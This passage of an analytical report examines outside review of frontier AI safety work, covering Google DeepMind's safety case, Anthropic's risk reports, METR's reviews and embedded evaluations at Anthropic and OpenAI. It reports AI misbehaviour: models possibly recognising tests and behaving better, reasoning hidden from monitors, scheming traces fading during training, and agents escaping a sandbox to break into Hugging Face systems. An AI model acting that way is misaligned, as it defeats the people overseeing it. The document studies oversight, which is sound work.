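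Google DeepMind changed its rules on 17 April 2026, ten days before the review's date. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model with enough stealth and situational awareness reaches a "Tracked Capability Level", a threshold for risks that are significant but less than severe. The company will then assess the remaining risk periodically, and an internal governance body must find it acceptable before any public release or high-risk internal use. This is clearer than the 2025 arrangement, but the framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of the higher, "critical" levels. A model below every threshold is considered acceptable without one, so an argument that a model lacks the dangerous abilities, like the one published in 2025, wouldn't have to be a safety case. Google DeepMind decides when to involve outside experts.

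### What a reviewer needs from the developer

The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing what Google DeepMind presumably knew, such as how its staff used the model. Their review ends with a long list of what a developer should hand over. The table compares their main requests with what they found in the published case.

| What the developer should provide | What the 2025 case offered |
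|---|---|
| The decision that the document supports, and whether it is a justification for deployment or a piece of research | Unclear |
| The full argument, with its claims, evidence, defeaters and weakest parts | A clear structure and a list of defeaters, but no assessment of confidence |
| A description of the whole system, including tools, memory, monitoring and human supervisors | Very little |
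| The setting: who uses the model, for what tasks, with what access and under whose oversight | "Internal deployment", with few details |
| The design of each test, including prompts, model versions, pass marks and precautions against sandbagging | Detailed descriptions and open-source tests, but no precautions against sandbagging |
| Engineering records: hazards, routes to harm, target risk levels, the rigour required and the remaining risk | Three informal accounts of possible threats |
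| How long the case holds and which changes would invalidate it | "Immediate successors" within four months |

Ideally, trusted reviewers would also run the tests themselves, read transcripts and logs, and see how the monitoring works in practice. If the company can't allow that, the reviewers ask for sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were in use. A company whose safety argument relies on human oversight should be able to show who oversaw the model and what they could do to stop it.

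The reviewers accept that companies must keep some of the evidence confidential, including details of their infrastructure and monitoring. But they say the public version should state that the withheld evidence exists and explain its part in the argument, and that trusted reviewers should have access to it where possible. They also recommend that the company itself, rather than named employees, be the author of any safety case behind a deployment decision, since the company is responsible for the decision.

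Four person-months is a long time for a company that wants to release a model soon, and the reviewers leave open how much faster a review could be. Some of the work would be easy to cut. Two members used a formal method to rate the strength of the evidence and found the exercise valuable, but its results weren't directly useful. More importantly, the team spotted many of the main problems on a first reading, after about a week of background study. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing more work. A company could probably get this kind of response in time if it shared a draft a few weeks before a release.

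## Anthropic's risk reports: sharing with the board and outside reviewers together

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to work from a published paper, long after Google had released the model. Anthropic has a rule that would put outside reviewers in a better position by giving them the full text of a risk report no more than a week after Anthropic's board gets it. But the rule doesn't apply to every report, and Anthropic's executives have normally made their decision by the time reviewers get the text.

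### From the first draft to the board

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and safeguards as of a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model and any internal model that Anthropic thinks could be significantly more dangerous than those in earlier reports, either because the model might act against its developer's wishes in a sensitive setting or because it could automate research.

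Staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and write a draft. Their colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic says it will usually also ask trusted outsiders for feedback at this point. This may be outsiders' best chance to change the outcome, but Anthropic doesn't promise to ask every time or to publish their feedback.

The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and how Anthropic will proceed with developing and deploying its models. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

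The executives usually don't need anyone's approval. The exception is a report that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must both approve such a report.

If outsiders are reviewing the report, Anthropic gives it to them within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic says it will try to work toward a process in which the outside review finishes before the board's, and may later require this, but it hasn't set a date. Until then, reviewers can mostly hope to persuade people to reverse a decision. They have a better chance when the board has to vote, but even then the board doesn't have to wait for their comments.

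The rule also covers only risk reports. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, which can be part of the system card, but it doesn't have to show the analysis to reviewers first. A reviewer could receive a risk report alongside the board in March, then learn about an important new model in May on the same day as the public.

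### An example with dates

Suppose Anthropic chooses 1 March as the coverage date and sends the report to the board on 20 March.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The report describes models and safeguards as of this day |
| Before 20 March | Staff finish and criticise the draft, and the two executives approve it |
| 20 March | The board and the Trust receive the report |
| 27 March | Last day for Anthropic to give reviewers the report |
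| 31 March | Last day for Anthropic to publish it |
| 26 April | Reviewers who received the report on 27 March should have commented |

If Anthropic uses all the time it is allowed, outside reviewers get the report four days before the public gets a redacted version, and the public then waits another 26 days for their review. Journalists and customers will have mostly finished reading about the report by then.

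Finishing the review before the board sees the report would be difficult, because a 30-day review ending on 20 March would have to start on 18 February, eleven days before the date that the report describes. Anthropic could get round this by giving reviewers most of the report in draft and updating it afterwards. Some parts, such as the account of how Anthropic monitors its models, probably won't change much in a month.

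The coverage date is a recent addition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, required each report to cover every model that was public when it was published. Anthropic says the coverage date lets it be more thorough without having to add very recent events at short notice. The drawback is that a report may omit a model released two weeks before publication.

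### When Anthropic must get a review

Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment and a practice it is working toward. It must complete a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

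A report is significantly redacted if readers of only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide whether a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and Anthropic notes that they can complain if they think the public version leaves out too much.

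Requiring both conditions makes some sense, because if Anthropic publishes nearly everything, any expert can review it. But the definition only mentions redactions, and a company can also omit sensitive evidence when writing a report. METR had no specific redactions to assess in the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that it reviewed, yet the argument relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published.

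The Trust can also request a review of a whole report or some sections. It gained this power in April 2026, in version 3.2 of the policy, which also let it approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is a useful safeguard because the Trust can act even if the executives think a review is unnecessary. However, a review it requests may be private.

It is now unclear whether Anthropic's next report will need a full review. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 2 November 2026, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the R&D threshold. On 10 November it told the SEC that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the determination rests on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. In the system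 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't think this model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain.

Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out. The review rule depends on whether *a model* has crossed the threshold, but the threshold can depend on how fast the whole company is moving. Anthropic could therefore argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that no full review is due. That would be strange just after declaring the threshold met. It would also fit badly with the policy's overview of Anthropic's plans at this threshold, which includes review by at least one outside party and doesn't mention redactions. The August report came out on the 14th, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

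### What reviewers see and what they can publish

Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

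In a full review, each section must be seen by at least one reviewer, but Anthropic can divide the sections among several. It can remove material from the reviewers' copies only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so it can't withhold a passage just because it is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions.

Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or architecture. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

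Outside reviewers also assess the redactions without revealing what was removed. They describe the general kind and extent of the missing material, and say whether they accept Anthropic's stated reasons and whether it has fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. They must also say whether any missing passage matters to their disagreements with the report, which is the most useful part of the assessment for public readers.

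METR has already answered these questions several times. Anthropic removed five passages from its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that none of them had much influence on its conclusions. METR did object that Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and it thought Anthropic could have published part of another with little harm.

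Redactions had become a bigger problem by November 2026, when METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what was causing the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. His reason is serious, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR most on the question with the highest stakes.

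### METR's reviews so far

METR has reviewed two sabotage reports and one section of each of the two later risk reports. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models.

| Anthropic document | METR's review begins | METR's first written criticism | METR's review appears | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
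| Pilot sabotage report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | Not established | Not established | 28 October 2025 | Risk is low |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 25 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Risk is very low but not negligible; some of the reasoning is weak |
| Risk report of February 2026, R&D section | 6 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish this |
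| Risk report of August 2026, R&D section | Not established | Not established | 5 November 2026 | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

Anthropic used the 2025 pilot to practice for duties it expected to have later. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, an internal critique, and sample data from Anthropic's tests, and it interviewed key employees. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be able to do some harmful reasoning "instinctively", without writing it out where a monitor could read it. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor issues and six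 significant ones. The final version raised nine minor issues and three significant ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) dates the public version of the sabotage report to 10 February. METR began its official review on 11 February, when Anthropic gave it a version with the proposed redactions marked. METR also saw a draft internal critique and asked more than two dozen questions. This was better access than almost any outsider gets, but it came after the model's release.

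METR had two main objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have noticed when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result, which would make the tests less reassuring. METR had seen some bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, though none of it was severe. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR said it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

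Some of what METR learned wasn't in the report at all, so people who read only the public report couldn't take it into account. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected mistakes.

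METR's review of the February 2026 risk report also discussed the survey. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the answer of an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 first gave other answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

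METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is in some ways the harshest of the four. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In its review of the sabotage report, METR similarly said that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use.

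This makes METR's agreement less reassuring about Anthropic's decision. The executives who released Opus 4.6 on 5 February didn't have weeks of public use to look at, and a reviewer who read the report that day wouldn't have either. Such a reviewer would probably have told the board that the risk might well be very low but that the report didn't show it.

The August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. Its coverage date was 15 July, and Anthropic published it on 14 August, using all 30 days. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared 83 days later. Anthropic shared the private version of the report and extensive unpublished data with METR for the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly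 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be the same R&D threshold used to determine whether a model is highly capable. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic told the SEC that it had met that threshold. METR may have influenced this, but Anthropic had already warned of it three days before the review.

Each of the two risk report reviews covered only one section. METR said it hadn't reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, neither review would have counted as a full review unless other reviewers had covered the remaining sections.

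Anthropic also had more power over the reviews of early 2026 than its policy suggests. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact confidential material and veto publication. It didn't use the veto, and its only redaction was to have METR reword one minor point. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wanted to remove the veto in future. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic can't block publication under a later agreement that lets METR staff work with its risk team.

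### Reasons for sharing at the same time

A board mostly learns about a company from its executives, and executives who have just approved a report have an incentive to defend it. If Anthropic's directors had received METR's criticism of the staff survey along with the February report, they could have asked for a better survey, or at least a less confident conclusion.

METR's reviews are good evidence that outside criticism improves Anthropic's documents. Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report after reading METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. There is much less evidence that the reviews affect decisions about models. That isn't very surprising when the reviewer starts work after the release, and it is the best reason to start reviews earlier.

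Sharing the report early also makes it harder to rewrite later. Suppose a model causes serious harm in June and the company produces a March risk report that discusses this danger. If a reviewer has had a copy since March, she can say whether it included that discussion. METR has already done something similar with the Opus 4.6 report. It reviewed both the original and revised versions, explained how its reviews differed, and recommended that people read its review of the original. It published both reviews on the same day (METR, 2026), so readers can see which objections Anthropic dealt with only after METR had raised them. A confidentiality agreement may stop a reviewer from quoting a deleted passage, but she can usually still say that the company deleted something important.

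### Objections

The most obvious worry is delay. Sharing the report with reviewers and the board in the same week causes no delay, but it may achieve little, because the board gets the full benefit only if it waits for the review. The wait might be short. METR gave Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report after 14 days and a list of its disagreements with the February report after 19. The board could ask for a short opinion after two weeks and let the reviewers publish the full version later. Delay also matters less for a periodic report than for a product launch, since most of the models in the report are already in use. If the report reveals an urgent danger, the company can act before the review is finished.

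Leaks are a more serious concern for some passages than others. But at least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report, so a few outside reviewers add little to the number of people who might leak it. Reviewers could increase the risk more if their computers are less secure than Anthropic's. They could then read the most sensitive sections on Anthropic's machines, which is safer than leaving those sections out.

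Employees may also write less frankly if they know that outsiders will read their work, and this probably happens to some extent. Anthropic told METR several things about Opus 4.6 that it had left out of the report, including that a scan of its training environments for dangerous incentives had failed to run on 4% of them. METR found this out because it could ask questions, so the best response to guarded writing may be to give reviewers more access. There is also some evidence that Anthropic can be frank in a document meant for outsiders. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier, in the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

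Legal risk is harder to dismiss. Most of it comes from writing the report, because an American court can generally order a company in a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, even ones it has never shown to anyone. Sharing the report adds to the risk. The company's opponents can also demand the reviewers' notes, drafts and messages, and a company can lose the right to keep its lawyers' advice secret if it shows that advice to outsiders. Anthropic's policy lets it remove text from the reviewers' copy if sharing that text would endanger its legal right to confidentiality. The company expects to do this rarely, and it could avoid most of these cases by keeping legal advice in a separate document.

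If a reviewer warns the board in writing that the evidence is inadequate, and the board goes ahead and people are hurt, her warning could be the most damaging document at the trial. Redaction can't solve this problem. The risk is partly good for the public, because it gives directors a strong reason to take her seriously. But it could also lead a company's lawyers to advise against inviting reviewers, or to prefer lenient ones, and companies can take that advice as long as review is mostly voluntary. A legal duty to obtain a review would help, as would a rule like Anthropic's that lets a separate body request one and approve the reviewers.

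Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that trading in Anthropic's shares was due to begin on 19 November 2026. After that, a reviewer with an unpublished risk report could have information that would move the share price. Anthropic already bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it may also want to publish reports sooner after sharing them, which would give reviewers even less time.

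Thirty days already looks too short. METR needed 29 days from the start of its review to publish on the Opus 4.6 report, and 63 days for one section of the February report. A single organisation is unlikely to review all 186 pages of a report like August's well in a month, and a rushed review could be worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise be suspicious. Anthropic can divide the report among several reviewers, which should help with everything except arguments that run across sections. Reviewers can also admit what they haven't had time to check. An honest "uncertain" after two weeks is more useful to a board than firm agreement three months later, and METR's table of verdicts on the Opus 4.6 report includes both "mostly agree" and "uncertain".

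### Critics of version 3

Much of the criticism of version 3 is about what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that in the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3 has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and then only while it believes it has a significant lead.

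Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed this change among the reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Amodei's defence as a need for more flexibility. The policy explains more fully that if one company pauses while others go ahead, the least careful developers may end up setting the pace.

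Calvin's criticism also matters for outside review. Under the old policy, a reviewer who showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards could have pointed to Anthropic's promise to stop. Under version 3, if a reviewer shows that the risk is high, Anthropic could reply that the benefits justify it or that its competitors are worse. It would have to make that argument in the report, and if it relied heavily on the comparison with competitors, the board and the Trust would have to approve. A reviewer can still criticise the argument in public, but she has fewer fixed promises to hold the company to.

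Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he initially doubted the value of Anthropic's risk reports and was wrong, because the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His praise depends on the assumption that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst information. He can't check that from the public version, but a reviewer who had the full report and could question Anthropic's staff could at least look for omissions.

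## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports started from text that Anthropic had already written, but evaluators who work inside a company can start much earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can look at test results, incident logs and draft safety arguments while staff are still using them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access in September 2026. Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise, but both companies still have considerable influence over what the public reads.

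### What evaluators can learn from inside

A reader of a system card has to trust the company's description of how it monitors its models. An embedded evaluator can read the description, try to get past the monitoring, and ask the engineers who built it about anything that surprised her. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining documents, systems and interviews because each can expose gaps in the others. The documents they list as useful include safety cases, board minutes and records of decisions to deploy a model. With those records, an evaluator could have found out fairly quickly whether Google DeepMind used its 2025 safety case to make a decision, which the six outside reviewers could not establish.

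Some evidence also disappears before a company writes anything for outsiders. A model may show signs of scheming during training and later stop showing them because it has learned to leave them out of its written reasoning or word them innocently. Tests of the finished model could then miss the problem. Charnock and colleagues cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators with access to versions of a model saved during training can track such changes while training continues, so the work needn't delay a release.

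In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mostly need access to people.

Models may also behave differently for insiders. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found in August 2026 that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but a model may be unable to distinguish an outside evaluator using a company laptop and account from an employee.

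### The first visits

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents working for Anthropic's staff with limited supervision. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR said one would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that an outside tester would probably have missed it.

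Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. But this was a single visit by one person to one part of one system, and METR's public report describes no formal procedure for what happens if Anthropic declines to fix something.

METR included the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which also drew on answers from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a questionnaire about capabilities, internal AI use and monitoring. METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, but it removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

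The second engagement followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers originally had two days on site. OpenAI then agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, to let them settle open questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

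The researchers could read records of what the agents had done, but they couldn't look directly at the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved, so they couldn't test an explanation by putting the same model in a similar situation. They also had far too much to read and had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In six days, the three researchers produced a useful account of the incident, but they could check only a small part of the material themselves.

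OpenAI hosted another pilot at about the same time, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended.

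### The promises of September 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and promised an outside team ongoing access to Anthropic. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, along with the right to publish its findings. Outside evaluators would be able to confirm that a company had slowed down and was following its stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

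Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

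The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Transluce's head of governance, has endorsed embedded assessments that meet minimum conditions. It says evaluators should keep full editorial control, declare and manage their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and refuse any payment that depends on what they find. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter with similar demands.

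The forum also has a standard called AEF-1, under which evaluators answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one such disclosure, from an ordinary outside test by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, but SecureBio got only four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The standard let readers see how rushed the work had been, though it didn't get SecureBio more time.

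On 22 September OpenAI published what it wants from outside assessors, listing four areas to test and seven principles. One principle, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), is that the company should have time to fix the problems an assessor finds before the assessor publishes them.

A week later, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and this pledge is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could arguably meet it without giving any evaluator a desk or a laptop, by hiring an auditor to check a few written policies once a year.

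### What the companies have signed since

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR has the highest of three levels of access and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without approval, but they learn less. At the lowest level, where SecureBio does narrow reviews, evaluators still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

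OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them will assess some part of its safety work:

- **Apollo Research** will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight, or that of their successors.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
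- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in analysing the inner workings of models. It will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps to build a system isn't in a good position to judge it for the public.

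The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only; evaluators couldn't disclose redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can request removals in certain categories, and METR can comment on them |
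| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

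OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. The clearest evidence comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR had proposed a more expansive alignment assessment than the one OpenAI accepted, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Mother Jones quotes. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

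Access to staff is another weak point. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a loss because an employee who thinks a safety test was badly done is more likely to say so to a colleague than in a document for outsiders. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

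Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and with credible partners. But he suspects the company is retreating from Altman's promise, partly because it linked the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention the promise. The agreements satisfy the accord's clause much better than a yearly policy check would. Whether OpenAI is retreating should become clearer in early 2027, when it and Transluce plan to begin a fuller assessment with broader access.

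### Who decides what the public reads

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public disclosure. At the first, the public doesn't learn that an assessment took place. At the second, the evaluator publishes a notice with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates, but no findings. At the third, a summary report gives the main findings, the evaluator's access and the important limitations, but little evidence. At the fourth, a detailed report also explains the methods and evidence, so readers can judge whether the conclusions follow.

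The more detail a company discloses, the longer the disclosure takes to prepare and the more likely it is to reveal a trade secret or a weakness that an attacker could use. But less detailed disclosures can mislead people. Customers may take a bare notice as a sign that the company passed, even if the evaluators found something alarming. OpenAI's summer pilot produced a summary, while METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident produced a detailed report.

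Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer would see each report first, correct factual errors and redact sensitive passages on narrow grounds. The evaluator would have the final say on everything else and would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then state publicly which recommendations it accepts, how it will carry them out, and why it rejects any others.

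They also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would distort the published record, since companies would mostly release good results. Readers would also soon learn to assume the worst about companies that disclosed only the purpose and dates, so the clause would protect those companies less than they had hoped. The paper ultimately recommends that developers not be able to block findings.

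Anthropic and OpenAI now describe editorial control in similar words. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but couldn't redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Apollo says the same about its agreement with OpenAI. An opinion piece in Financial Express notes that both companies have spoken in favour of evaluators' editorial freedom, and asks who gets the final say when a company and an evaluator disagree about what to publish.

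The important differences are in the grounds for redaction. According to UA.News, Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged advice and details of model architecture. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which includes nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. OpenAI had a similarly broad right to redact the report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may redact sparingly, but the evaluator has little basis for objecting if it doesn't.

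Narrow redaction categories don't guarantee a readable report either. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the company's research speedup will continue. That analysis doesn't obviously count as customer data, legal advice or model architecture. Either Anthropic's list is longer than these examples, the company interprets it broadly, or older terms applied to the study, which had been under way for months. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, predicted this kind of difficulty when she told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

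The *Financial Express* piece suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. This would help with disputes like the one over bottlenecks, because neither METR nor Anthropic is neutral about them. For now, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which at least makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This protects the company, and probably the public, from a report based on rumor. It also gives OpenAI control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that exists only in employees' memories. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*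 (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot.

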